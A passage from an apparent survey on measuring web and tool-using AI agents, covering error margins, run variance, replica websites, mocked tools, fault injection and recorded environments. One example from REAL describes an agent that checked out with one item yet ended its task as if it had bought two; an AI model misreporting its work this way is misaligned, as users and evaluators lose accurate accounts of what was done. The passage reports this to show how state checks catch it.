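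The formula fails at the extremes. Operator passed all 35 tasks on Apple's site, which gives a margin of zero, as if a 36th task could not possibly fail. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives a range of 90% to 100% for Apple and 21% to 51% for Booking.com, which had about 12 successes in 35 tasks. The choice of interval matters most when researchers try each task only a few times. In D'Oro and colleagues' simulation with three attempts, the usual 95% interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval came close to 95%.

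Both formulas assume that tasks are independent, but tasks on the same website share its menus, calendars and defences. Operator's score on 535 tasks has a margin of 3.9 points if the tasks are independent. If there are about 35 tasks per site, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between tasks on the same site, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 34 × 0.1 = 4.4 and the margin roughly doubles, to 8.2 points. The wider margin is appropriate for a claim about websites in general, but not for a claim about these particular sites, because differences between them are then not a source of error.

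D'Oro and colleagues handle the grouping with a hierarchical bootstrap. They repeatedly draw random tasks within each app, then random versions of each task, then random attempts, and recalculate the score each time. The spread of these scores gives the margin of error. When they redrew only the attempts, the resulting interval contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing at all three levels raised this to 95%. They developed the method for simulated phone apps that they could reset and vary, and they argue against depending on live services at all. On a live site, the closest equivalent to a new version of the task is a run on another day.

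### How much scores move between runs

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one agent on the same 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use. This is an unusually large number of repeats. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Both the agent and the model judge varied between runs, and the judge wrote new criteria each time.

Scores on larger live benchmarks vary less. Yang and colleagues ran parts of their PersonaTrail test three times, and the standard deviation stayed within 1.4 points. Some of the variation that people attribute to live websites probably comes from the models. Yang and colleagues blame mainly the websites, because they had set the models' temperature, which controls random word choice, to 0. That explanation is doubtful because *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found standard deviations above 1.5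 points at temperature 0 in coding tests, which involve no live websites.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) warns that two runs can have nearly the same success rate and still disagree on many individual tasks, partly because of timeouts and server errors. Its remedy is to report pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) and pass^3 (success in all three) alongside the average.

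### Making a comparison fair

The most useful step is to run both agents on the same task at nearly the same time, from the same country and with equivalent accounts. If a shop is down or has just moved its filters, the problem affects both agents and mostly cancels out when their scores are compared. The effects of A/B tests don't cancel in a single pair of runs, since each agent may get a different version of the site, but they average out over many pairs. Testers should also alternate which agent goes first, because the first visit may make the site more likely to block the second agent.

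Pairing helps with sampling error as well. In ClawBench's original results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 51 of the 153 tasks and Qwen 3.5 passed 40, a gap of 7.2 points. Someone who knows only the totals has to treat them as independent, which gives the gap a margin of 10.2 points. With results for each task, the margin depends on b, the number of tasks that only the first agent passed, and c, the number that only the second passed:

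1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

If Sonnet alone passed 21 tasks and Qwen alone passed 10, the margin would be 7.0 points, and Sonnet's lead would just exceed it. If the counts were 36 and 25, the margin would be 9.9 points, and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

Repeated runs reduce the error from the agent's own randomness. In an analysis of 500 coding tasks, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs and a 1-point improvement about 36, since halving the error takes four times as many runs. Few teams could do 36 runs on live websites. Three runs on one afternoon would measure the agent's consistency, but the same temporary fault could affect all of them, so testers should spread runs over several days. Repeating runs doesn't make up for having too few tasks or a biased judge.

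Shared test software removes many of the remaining differences. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, including Online-Mind2Web, for about $40,000. Earlier researchers had tested at least four of these models with the same agent software on only two of the nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace a model without changing its name. A test report therefore needs a date because both the model and the websites can change.

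The published logs of all 21,730 runs let other researchers rescore the runs with a new judge, leave out tasks that have since broken, and calculate paired margins. Researchers can't do any of this when a developer publishes only a score, such as "87%".

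## How are controlled websites and tools built, and what do they get wrong?

Benchmark makers can remove most of the obstacles to a fair comparison by running the websites themselves. Every agent starts from the same page, with the same stock, prices and customer account, and its orders don't affect a real shop.

Controlled websites are useful partly because testers can reset them after an agent changes something. *WebArena* (2023) stores each website and its data in a Docker image, a file from which another computer can start an identical copy. After an agent has created a user or deleted a post, the tester discards the running copy and starts a fresh one, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. In *WebHarbor*, the suite of 153 offline rebuilds, the average reset takes 6.7 seconds. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, gives each agent its own browser cookie,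 so several agents can use one copy of a site at once without seeing each other's changes.

Testers can also access a controlled site's database, so a program can look up whether a booking went through. On a live site, a judge usually has to infer this from screenshots, and model judges often get it wrong. If the task was to cancel the second of two reservations, the program can also check that the first still exists, which a judge would see only if the agent opened a page that showed it.

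Training needs controlled websites even more than testing does. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and software adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. A hundred attempts at each of WebHarbor's 2,288 training tasks would mean almost 229,000 visits. OpenWebRL trained an agent on 704 live websites, so live training is possible, but an agent can hardly practise buying things there. Developers who build their own sites can also train an agent on a known weakness. Two of the twelve training worlds in Microsoft's *Echoverse* each focus on many forms of a single control, date pickers in one and nested filters in the other.

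Finally, testers who control a site can change one thing and keep the rest the same. If an agent regularly succeeds with a plain date box and fails with a calendar, the calendar is the likely cause of the failures.

### Real software with imported data

The most direct way to get a realistic website is to install working software and fill it with content. WebArena does this for its four main sites, which are a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. The code-hosting site, for example, runs on GitLab. WebArena also includes a map and an encyclopedia, and it has 812 tasks with programs to check the outcomes.

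Real tasks often span several sites. Someone opening an account at a shop, for example, may have to find a confirmation message in a mailbox. Grinstead, Kerschbaumer and colleagues built the Zoo, a simulated web for such tasks, and describe it in *From the Wild Web to the Zoo*. Grinstead's code page for the project, *The Zoo*, lists 18 sites, including a shop, a team chat and a web analytics service. The sites run in one private network with its own mail server and login server, and the main databases return to their starting state when the tester restarts them.

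Installed software has an advantage over a purpose-built copy because nobody designed its menus, error messages and oddities for a test. The imported data may not fit the software, though. Grinstead (2025), in *Shrinking Visual Web Arena*, gives an example from the Reddit-like forum in VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with more pictures. The forum has 31,464 posts, and when a visitor upvotes a post with a score above 13,000, the score falls to 1. The import apparently included each post's total but not the individual votes, so when the forum software recounts after the upvote, it counts only the visitor's own.

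An agent that checks its work could reasonably conclude that it had broken something and try to undo the vote. Grinstead considers the fault minor for basic testing but a problem for tasks that depend on accurate counts. Such sites are also inconveniently large. The forum alone was a 49.8 GB download, and he reduced it only to 38.2 GB because most of it is pictures.

### Replicas built by hand

In *REAL* (2025), Garg, Caples and colleagues imitated 11 well-known websites, including Amazon (as Omnizon) and Gmail (as GoMail). They built the sites with ordinary web-development tools and fixed all prices, stock, messages and the date, so that "tomorrow" means the same day in every run. The agent's browser stores every change the agent makes. When the agent finishes, it opens a special address, and a program compares the stored data from before and after the task.

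This comparison catches a common failure. In one run, an agent had to buy two items on Omnizon but pressed the wrong button for the second, checked out with one item in the cart and ended the task as if it had bought both. A judge relying on the agent's final message would have passed the run. Some of the 112 tasks are impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist, and the agent succeeds by reporting the problem.

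The agent is already logged in on every site, and Garg and colleagues deliberately left out CAPTCHAs. Because the data is fixed, no other customer can take the last room while the agent fills in the form. Garg and colleagues can, however, use the URL to trigger certain problems, such as a slow or failed search for a driver on the copy of Uber.

Among the early-2025 models tested on the replicas with the makers' own agent software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, completing 41% of the tasks. People completed 96% with a limit of three minutes per task. OpenAI's computer-using model, which powered Operator, completed 7%. The same technology scored about 60% on the live tasks of Online-Mind2Web, so the 7% probably reflects a poor connection between the model and the test software. Using a fixed replica of a website does not standardize the software around the model.

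### Websites written by language models

In WebForge, AI agents do all the construction work. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the process with a task in which a couple wants to book a wedding venue in May 2026:

1. One model drafts the task and a second revises it. The first draft had three price levels and no service fee. The revision has four levels, a 10% fee that appears early on one page, and a preference for a Saturday.
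2. An agent studies real websites for their style, in this case three from the wedding business, collects or generates pictures, and writes the pages. The result is a folder of files that opens in any browser without a server.
3. Another agent checks the site against a list of rules, repairs faults and adds distractions. It expanded the wedding site from 8 pages to 18, because links such as "Blog" and "Contact" had led nowhere.
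4. A last agent receives the solution and carries it out in a browser, in at most 50 steps. The makers keep the task only if the result matches the reference answer.

The finished task requires the agent to combine information from two pictures. A colour-coded calendar shows affordable dates from 15 to 31 May, and a chart shows white roses in full bloom from 13 to 19 May. The only Saturday in both ranges is 16 May. The venue costs $3,200 and catering for 80 guests at $90 each costs $7,200, so the total with the fee is $11,440. If the agent books the wrong date or menu, the site still confirms the booking, as a real venue would, but issues a different, normal-looking confirmation code.

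Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 (74%) passed the final check. The check kept 160 of 180 tasks about finding and analysing information but only 115 of 180 consumer transactions, presumably because a shop has more parts that can break. The selection therefore favoured lookups, as in live benchmarks, even though no real purchase was at risk.

Passing the check shows only that one agent, with the solution in hand, could reach the answer, so the site may still have faults. In the wedding example, the checking agent typed the date as 2026-05-16. The site parsed this as a day in the year 516, set the venue's rent at $0 and went on to the review page with a total of $7,920. The agent noticed, entered the date in another format and eventually got the right total. Date fields on live sites such as Insurify cause similar trouble, but a working booking system would have rejected a date in the past.

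Other faults may have gone unnoticed. All 14 model set-ups that Yuan and colleagues tested failed the same 107 of the 934 tasks. They regard these as the hardest part of the benchmark, which is plausible for the 69 at the top difficulty level. But 15 are at the easiest level, where ten of the 14 set-ups could solve the average task. Someone should check those 15 by hand before counting them as model failures.

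### Copies that people inspect

WebHarbor also relies on coding agents, but it copies named websites and has people check the results. Each site begins with a set of tasks, because a site as large as Amazon can't be rebuilt in full. For the 15 sites in WebVoyager, WebHarbor reuses that benchmark's tasks. For the other sites, contributors named each site's main functions and a language model turned them into tasks, which people then revised.

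1. A coding agent explores the live site in a browser, records its pages, pictures and forms, and writes a working copy with its own database.
2. An agent specifies the tasks in detail, including the login details and the data that each one requires.
3. An agent carries out every task on the copy and adds whatever page, button or record is missing.
4. An agent adds at least five near misses for each task, such as a jacket that has the right size and colour but costs too much.
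5. An agent fixes the starting database and checks that a reset restores it exactly.

Human reviewers then compare the copy with the original, carry out the tasks themselves and send faults back to the coding agent. The makers added this stage because of faults found in a pilot with 26 sites. Coding agents can build sites on which the target tasks work, but 13 of the pilot sites had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. These counts are from before human review, so they are weak evidence about the finished suite.

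A website copy built for particular tasks has little beyond what those tasks need. The instructions to the coding agents suggest 50 to 200 main items per site, while a large shop has millions, and the makers replaced some interactive maps and live tickers with static versions. An agent can look through 200 products one by one but has to search well to find one among two million, so it may succeed on the copy with a strategy that would fail on the original.

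Nearly 32% of WebHarbor's 3,518 tasks require a login and 36% change something the site stores. Both kinds of task are rare in live benchmarks. WebHarbor could have included any mix of tasks because no real company was involved, but 65% are still searches for information.

### Canned answers and links that lead nowhere

A mocked tool leaves out the website. Suppose an agent has to find out whether a museum in Porto opens on Mondays. It calls a search tool, which returns one prepared result with a synthetic URL. When the agent opens the URL, the tool returns a prepared paragraph with the opening hours. The agent reports them and passes. Such a test costs little, harms nobody and never breaks, and it is adequate for checking whether an agent can call a tool and read the reply.

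The trouble starts when the agent does something that the makers did not prepare for.

| What the agent does | What the live web offers | What a simple mock returns | Skill that goes untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords its search | Different results | The same result, or none | Finding a source |
| Opens a second source to compare | A page that may disagree | An error, or the same text | Judging a source |
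| Follows a link to the holiday calendar | Exceptions to the usual hours | Nothing | Following up a detail |
| Notices that the page is from 2019 | A newer page elsewhere | No other page | Recovering from a bad page |

A mock like this can favour the worse agent. A careless agent passes by accepting the first result, while a careful one that looks for confirmation receives the same canned reply three times and may run out of steps or report that it could not verify the hours. Most people planning a long trip would prefer the careful agent.

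Makers can avoid some of these dead ends. The simulated services in Claw-Eval-Live keep a record of what the agent has changed, so an agent that edits a customer's address should find the new address when it looks again. Makers can also have a language model write a reply to any request. The agent then always receives something relevant, but two agents may receive different facts, which removes much of the benefit of control. In OSWorld 2.0, the makers host the websites that contain the information for the task and leave the open web reachable for everything else.

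Generated websites look more convincing but have similar gaps. The search page in WebForge's wedding example lists five venues, but only one has its own pages. The links to the other four open the same "Content Unavailable" notice, which is an improvement on the first version, where they did nothing. Any search that doesn't match the target venue returns the same five venues. An agent therefore can't compare two venues on this site, which is most of the work of choosing one. The missing pages may also lead an agent to conclude that the site is a test.

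### Faults that repeat in every run

A controlled environment gives the same result under the same conditions, even when that result is wrong. If a button doesn't work in a frozen copy of a website, it will fail in each of a hundred runs, and the success rate will look stable. On a live site, a temporary fault may disappear in the next run, and the inconsistent results can make it easier to notice.

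Faults of this kind are common in agent tests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), who drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, examined ten benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity. By their definition, a task is valid if only agents with the ability being tested can complete it, and if all agents with that ability can. A maze with a hidden exit would violate the first condition, because an agent could get out without solving the maze. The wedding site's date box threatens the second, because an agent could solve the whole puzzle and still fail the task because of a formatting quirk.

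Even with access to the database, it can be unclear whether an agent succeeded. WebHarbor scored the same 306 tasks with programs that inspect the final state and with a model judge. GPT-6 Astra, working through a browser interface, passed 86.7% according to the programs and 95.4% according to the judge, a difference of about 27 tasks. WebHarbor acknowledges that the programs may have rejected valid solutions nobody had foreseen, or the judge may have missed small mistakes. The 306 tasks were selected for agreement between the two methods in trial runs, so the disagreement is probably larger on the tasks left out.

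REAL has a similar problem. Su Kara and two colleagues at Microsoft Research reused its tasks but replaced the comparison of stored data with a language model's verdict, which they considered more accurate. An exact comparison can fail an agent for writing "Dinner with Ana" in a calendar when the expected entry ends with a full stop. Checks that allow for such variation take more work to write and, like a model judge, need testing on real runs.

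Human scores can help locate these faults. People completed about 78% of WebArena's tasks, according to Yuan and colleagues, compared with 96% of REAL's. WebArena's tasks may be harder, but unclear instructions and overly strict checks would also lower the human score. Steel's *Web navigation benchmark* lists a top agent score of 71.6%. As agents approach the human level, a growing share of their remaining failures may come from faults in the benchmark, and someone has to read the failed runs to find out.

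### Putting disorder back

Yuan and colleagues object that controlled sites are too clean, and their third agent adds some interruptions. On the wedding site, a cookie banner appears one second after the page loads. A pop-up offering a private tour covers the page after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds and doesn't return once the visitor closes it. The checking agent encountered this pop-up on its second step and had to close it before searching.

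The random delay slightly weakens the claim that runs are identical, since one agent may be halfway through a form when the offer appears and another may already have left the page. A fixed sequence of delays would solve this. Yuan and colleagues compare versions of their process by how many tasks pass the final check, so their results don't show how much the distractions hurt agents.

Their process also removes disorder found on real websites. The first version of the site used browser alert boxes for messages such as "Please enter a contact name." These boxes block many automated browsers, so an agent replaced them with text on the page. This made the task fairer but less like websites that still use alert boxes. The final check has a similar effect because it removes any task in which a distraction stops the checking agent.

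*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) simulates faults in the connection to a website without changing the site itself. A proxy, which is a program between the agent and the site, intercepts each page and can delay it or replace it with an error message. Testers can therefore add faults to almost any existing benchmark, including one that uses live sites. The main experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and simulated two kinds of temporary error that a person would try to fix by refreshing the page. In a further condition, the instructions advised the agent to do this.

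| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with advice | Server error | Server error, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, the agents mostly gave up after a network error. Their average run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2, and many immediately reported that the task was impossible. The WebVoyager agent handled server errors better because its software sends it to Google when a page fails, but this doesn't help when the connection itself seems to be down. Advising it to refresh the page nearly restored its score. The recovery is less certain for server errors, because Kara and colleagues report a gain of only 0.25% in their text but 11 points in their table.

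These are results of a stress test, in which the fault was part of the experiment, and they are much worse than what a user would see. If a share q of real sessions contains such a fault, the expected success rate is

(1 − q) × s₀ + q × s₁

where s₀ is the success rate without the fault and s₁ the rate with it. With the WebVoyager figures for network errors and a fault in 2% of sessions, this gives 0.98 × 42% + 0.02 × 2%, or 41.2%. The drop of 40 points becomes less than one. To estimate real performance, testers would need to know how often the faults occur, and Kara and colleagues chose theirs from studies published between 2005 and 2011.

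A third fault is that a copy can distort the effect of a disturbance. Kara and colleagues delayed scripts, the pieces of code that make buttons work, by ten seconds. This hurt agents on WebArena and REAL but not on the live WebVoyager sites, where success rose slightly. Live sites load so many scripts that delaying five of them made little difference, while the copies have few and depend on each one. The agents' browser software also differed, which may explain part of the difference in results.

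*StressWeb* builds the disturbances into its 10 generated websites. It runs each of its 149 tasks once on a clean site and once under each of six disturbances. It scores each run by the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field, so these figures are not success rates. The table gives averages over the eight models tested.

| Condition | What changes | Checkpoints passed |
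|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% |
| Hidden clutter | Decoy elements and broken-up text in the page's code | 49.9% |
| Failed actions | 35% of clicks and text entries have no effect | 46.2% |
| Distorted layout | Elements are tilted, moved or resized | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Double click, explained | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page says so | 31.3% |
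| Double click, unexplained | The same, without any notice | 26.2% |

People passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions. They needed 7.0 steps on the clean sites and 10.3 when actions failed at random, close to the 10.8 (7 ÷ 0.65) expected if they simply retried failed actions.

The least realistic change causes the largest drop. Few websites require a double click to open a page, so the 28-point loss shows that the models repeat behavior that works on almost all other sites. Pop-ups, which are common on real sites, cause an 11-point loss. An average over all six disturbances would mostly depend on how many strange ones the makers had included.

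The results without disturbances are also puzzling. The sites were easy for people, but the models averaged between 49 and 80 steps and passed barely half of the checkpoints. The small model o4-mini did best, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. Something other than the disturbances evidently hurt the agents' performance, possibly the software that connected them to the browser, and it may also have affected their recovery from disturbances.

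*TimeWarp* covers redesigns, which the other tests leave out. It presents successive versions of the same website to check whether an agent that can use one version can also use the next. A single frozen copy can't test this, even if it includes pop-ups.

### Disorder nobody thought of

All of these designs can add only the problems their makers thought to list, such as cookie banners, server errors or tilted buttons. Makers also tend to choose problems that are easy to imitate, so the lists cover less than they appear to. None of the experiments described here includes anti-bot defences, which Zhang and colleagues found to be the most common cause of failure on ClawBench's live sites.

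Combining known disturbances at random extends a list of them slightly, because it produces situations that nobody planned, such as a cookie banner that covers the error message for a rejected date. Real software extends the list further. In VisualWebArena, the forum software accidentally let an agent's vote wipe out 13,000 others, a situation the benchmark was not designed to test. However, this is a fault of the copy that visitors to the real Reddit would not encounter.

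Live runs are the best source of new problems to add to controlled sites. If an agent fails on a live site because a shop requires three sauces with an order of chicken nuggets, the makers of a controlled shop can add a similar rule and test a hundred agents on it. Controlled sites updated this way will always lag behind the web, but their problems will be observed rather than guessed, and live runs also show how common each problem is. WAREX could use these observations directly, because its proxy can reproduce a fault at a chosen rate.

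Makers could use the same records to estimate how much their copy leaves out. They could run an agent on live sites, label the cause of each failure, and count how many of those causes exist in the controlled version. Of the 26 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues read, eight (31%) had at least one cause that would be missing from a copy of the ClawBench sites without anti-bot defences. The sample is small and comes from a single agent, and a different browser set-up might have been blocked less often. The share of missing causes would still be a better measure of the copy's realism than the number of pop-ups on its pages.

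## Can recordings of the real web give both realism and stability?

A recording takes its content from a real website or service, so its makers don't have to invent it. It also gives every agent the same responses. But it contains only what somebody captured, and an agent may request something else.

Early recordings left agents little choice of route. According to *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), the 2017 project World of Bits stored websites' network traffic and replayed it offline, but only for simple tasks. In Mind2Web (2023), the agent predicts the next action on a saved page, then gets the next page from one person's recorded route, whatever it predicted. If the person opened a menu and the agent chooses the search box, the step counts as an error, even if the search would have worked just as well.

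### Replaying a website's traffic

Recording the traffic behind the pages lets agents interact with them more freely. When a browser opens a page, it sends requests to the site's server and receives text, pictures and scripts in reply. A recorder stores each request with its response, usually in a format such as WARC (Web Archive) or HAR (HTTP Archive). Later, a program replaces the server and answers each request with the stored response. The page's scripts run in the agent's browser as usual, which keeps many menus, calendars and sliders working.

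Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2025) built *WARC-Bench* this way. Its 200 test tasks use recordings of real websites and take a person at most 20 actions each, such as picking a start date or setting a slider. A program usually checks the page's final state. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 64.8% of the tasks, so the recordings kept at least some of what makes real pages difficult. The makers can add another website just by recording it.

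Matching requests is harder than it sounds, because sites put timestamps, random numbers and session IDs in them. The same click can produce a different request on Tuesday than it did on Monday, and an exact lookup then finds nothing. Kar and colleagues automated the repair for Weblica, a collection of environments for training agents:

1. An agent attempts a task on the live site while software records all the traffic.
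2. The software plays the session back and lists the requests that have no stored response.
3. It compares these with similar recorded requests to see which parts changed, and creates rules that ignore those parts. It also makes up responses to inessential requests, such as those to analytics services.
4. The agent works on the recording without an internet connection. The recording stays in the collection only if the agent completes the task.

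This produced about 15,600 recorded environments, far more than a team could copy by hand. The last step shows that every remaining task is possible, but it also removes the tasks that the agent, Qwen3-VL-32B, could not do. This is acceptable for training a smaller model, but a benchmark built the same way would lack hard tasks.

### From a successful run to a test

DynamicMCPBench, whose agents call outside services through the Model Context Protocol, records tool responses instead of web pages. Kamiński and colleagues start each task from a run that succeeded on live services:

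1. A language model reads the descriptions of the available tools and writes a request that a user might make.
2. An "explorer" agent tries to fulfil the request on the live services, while software records every call and response. Services that can change data run in a sandbox.
3. Another model, the "distiller", turns a successful run into a list of required effects. It notes which tools are interchangeable, which actions the agent must avoid, and which steps depend on earlier ones.
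4. Automatic checks reject about a quarter of these lists, for example because the request and the required effects don't match.
5. A tested agent receives the request, the tools it needs and eight distractors. Replay software answers its calls from the recording, and a program checks whether it produced the required effects. The agent passes only if it succeeds in all three attempts.

In one task, the user wants to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The request mentions the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and one year of prices. The explorer made 11 calls to a financial data service, and the distiller reduced them to six requirements:

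- look up current information on the three companies
- fetch quarterly earnings
- fetch one year of prices, using either of two tools
- fetch annual balance sheets
- fetch annual income statements
- produce a final message that contains six terms, including the company names and "balance sheet"

An agent that runs the task months later still receives the prices from the day of the recording, so a change in the market can't affect its score. The program also doesn't compare the agent's conclusions with a reference answer, which seems wise because human reviewers found DynamicMCPBench's reference answers fully correct only 79% of the time.

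### When an agent takes another route

The agent may make the recorded calls in a different order, and its wording only has to approximately match a recorded call. But a call with no recorded counterpart returns an error, so an agent that finds a valid new route fails.

The finance task shows how narrow the route can be. The requirements accept either of two tools for the price history, "download" or "get_price_history", but the explorer's published list of calls includes only the first. If that list is complete, an agent that chooses the second gets an error during replay. The user's request also lists three kinds of data and never mentions annual accounts. An agent that fetches only those three would miss two requirements, because the explorer happened to look up more.

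Human reviewers who checked one model's runs found the automatic scoring strict. They agreed with 488 of 514 automatic passes (95%) but would also have passed 230 of the 461 runs that the program failed. By their count, the model succeeded in 74% of the reviewed runs rather than 53%. Missing recordings explain only some of this difference, since the program can also reject a valid tool that the distiller omitted, or a final message with the wrong words. Kamiński and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds. Because the reviewers checked only one model, it is unclear whether the strictness also changes how models rank.

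Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to make a call that was not recorded. Suppose 95% of a competent agent's calls have a recorded counterpart and a single miss fails the task. The agent would then complete an 11-call task 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). Real agents can often recover from an error by trying another tool, so this estimate overstates the problem. Still, average success in DynamicMCPBench fell from 39% on tasks with one or two dependent steps to 13% on those with five or more, and the replay may account for part of that drop.

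Models that make the same choices as the explorer might also have an advantage. Kamiński and colleagues compared each model's results on tasks its own family had helped write with its results on the rest. The average advantage was only 0.5 points, but individual models varied widely. GLM-5.1 scored 72% on its own family's tasks and 46% on the others, while MiniMax-M3 scored 24% and 43%. Leaving out each model's own-family tasks barely changed the ranking.

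DynamicMCPBench has a live mode that lets agents take any route, but doesn't use it for the leaderboard because two thirds of the calls repeated on live services returned a different result. Recording several agents' successful runs for each task would be a compromise, since replay could then answer more calls without making the results depend on the date.

### Freezing a collection instead of a route

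Benchmark makers can also avoid dead ends by supplying a response when the recording has none. StableToolBench, a 2024 benchmark, stores tool responses and uses a simulator to make up replies to unrecorded calls. Kamiński and colleagues describe a travel-planning benchmark that instead returns the most similar stored response, which is real but may answer a slightly different question.

Research tasks are easier to freeze, because an agent that only searches and reads doesn't change anything. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 difficult questions from an earlier live-web benchmark. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer, and asked for web pages with the evidence needed to support the answer. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking and completing the evidence. The researchers added distracting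 pages by splitting each question into about seven simpler searches and saving the results. An agent can enter any query, but it searches only this collection.

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a much larger stored web. It has 89 research tasks, such as finding the original source of a statistic. Before testing, software ran many searches around each task's subject and stored the pages it found, typically between 10,000 and 111,000 per task, depending on the type of task. Bosse and colleagues didn't use agents to choose these searches, because a collection assembled by one agent might favour similar agents.

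Deep Research Bench stores its web pages but still sends each query to a live Google search. The software then removes every result for which it has no stored page, so the order of the remaining results depends on Google's current ranking. Bosse and colleagues assume this has little effect. But as Google returns more pages published after the recording, agents may get shorter and shorter lists of results. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this problem by running its own search engine.

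| Environment | What its makers freeze | What happens outside the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Pages on one person's route | A different action counts as an error |
| WARC-Bench | A website's traffic during a visit | The agent sees an error |
| DynamicMCPBench | Tool responses from a successful run | The call returns an error |
| StableToolBench | Individual tool responses | A simulator makes up a response |
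| BrowseComp-Plus | A document collection | Searches never find other pages |
| Deep Research Bench | Large collections of web pages | Other pages disappear from the search results |

### How frozen and live scores differ

Bosse and colleagues ran the same agents on the same tasks using both the live web and the stored version, all within two months. The scores range from 0 to 1 and include partial credit on some tasks, so they are not success rates.

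| Model | Live web | Stored web | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
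| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the 11 models scored lower on the stored web, and the average fell by about 0.03. The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to a tie for first. The gap between the best and worst scores also shrank, from 0.31 to 0.23. Missing pages would explain the smaller gap if stronger agents more often looked for sources the makers had not stored. Chance may also have contributed, since each agent attempted each task only twice.

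Gaps in a collection can also make a task easier. Bosse and colleagues point out that benchmark makers can predict the path to the right answer much better than the many paths to wrong ones. If they fail to store a misleading page, no agent can fall for it.

BrowseComp-Plus allows a looser comparison. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the benchmark's questions with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a modern search model. Chen and colleagues report 59.9% for GPT-5 with Google search. A frozen collection can therefore look harder or easier than the live web, depending on the search engine used with it.

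The size of the collection also affects scores. When Chen and colleagues added more than nine million documents, the score of Qwen3-32B, a weak model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the modern search model but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. They conclude that the smaller collection is adequate because the search methods still ranked in the same order. That result supports using the smaller collection for comparisons, but a score of 70% on 100,000 documents doesn't mean that an agent would find 70% of such answers on the open web.

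### What a recording cannot calculate

A stored response can't replace the calculations on a company's server. A hotel site, for example, works out a price from the arrival date, length of stay and number of guests. With 30 possible dates, 14 lengths of stay and four party sizes, a complete recording would need 1,680 responses for one hotel. Chen and colleagues removed 42 questions about distances because they required Google Maps, and saved map pages could not calculate routes between arbitrary places.

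Purchases are harder still, because each action should change what comes next. If an agent puts two shirts in a basket but the recorded visitor bought one, the replay has no correct total to return. Even if the agent copies the visitor exactly, the order history won't show the new purchase unless that page was recorded again afterwards. Similarly, a replay can return the page that followed a correct password, but it can respond properly to a wrong one only if someone recorded that mistake too.

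Recordings preserve pages personalised for whoever made them, so an agent acting for a vegetarian in Toronto would get someone else's recommendations, prices and saved address. Saving finished pages instead of recording traffic loses even more. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), which tests software on saved pages, warns that they may not reproduce a service's logins, remote requests, timers or changes of state.

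Kar and colleagues handle these cases by adding 2,810 generated websites to Weblica's recordings. The generated sites can store a basket or an edited profile in the browser, so an agent can practise tasks that change stored data. This covers more kinds of tasks, but a language model wrote the sites for them, and these are the tasks where recordings of real sites would have been most useful.

Recordings also tend to leave out well-defended websites, because the defences block the recorder. Srivastava and colleagues often could not archive sites that block robots or use the security service Cloudflare. *AgentHeal* (2026) shows that a recording can still include some barriers. It replays real responses together with each site's rules for automated visitors, and tests whether an agent that can't open a page finds a legitimate alternative. Replay can reproduce a fixed refusal, but reproducing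 a defence that tracks how the visitor types and moves the mouse requires running software.

Existing web archives can't fully replace custom recordings. *TimeWarp* explains that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine returns errors for pages and page states it never saved, and limits how quickly visitors can request pages. An agent could read an old article there but couldn't reliably use an old shopping site.

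### Sharing other people's pages

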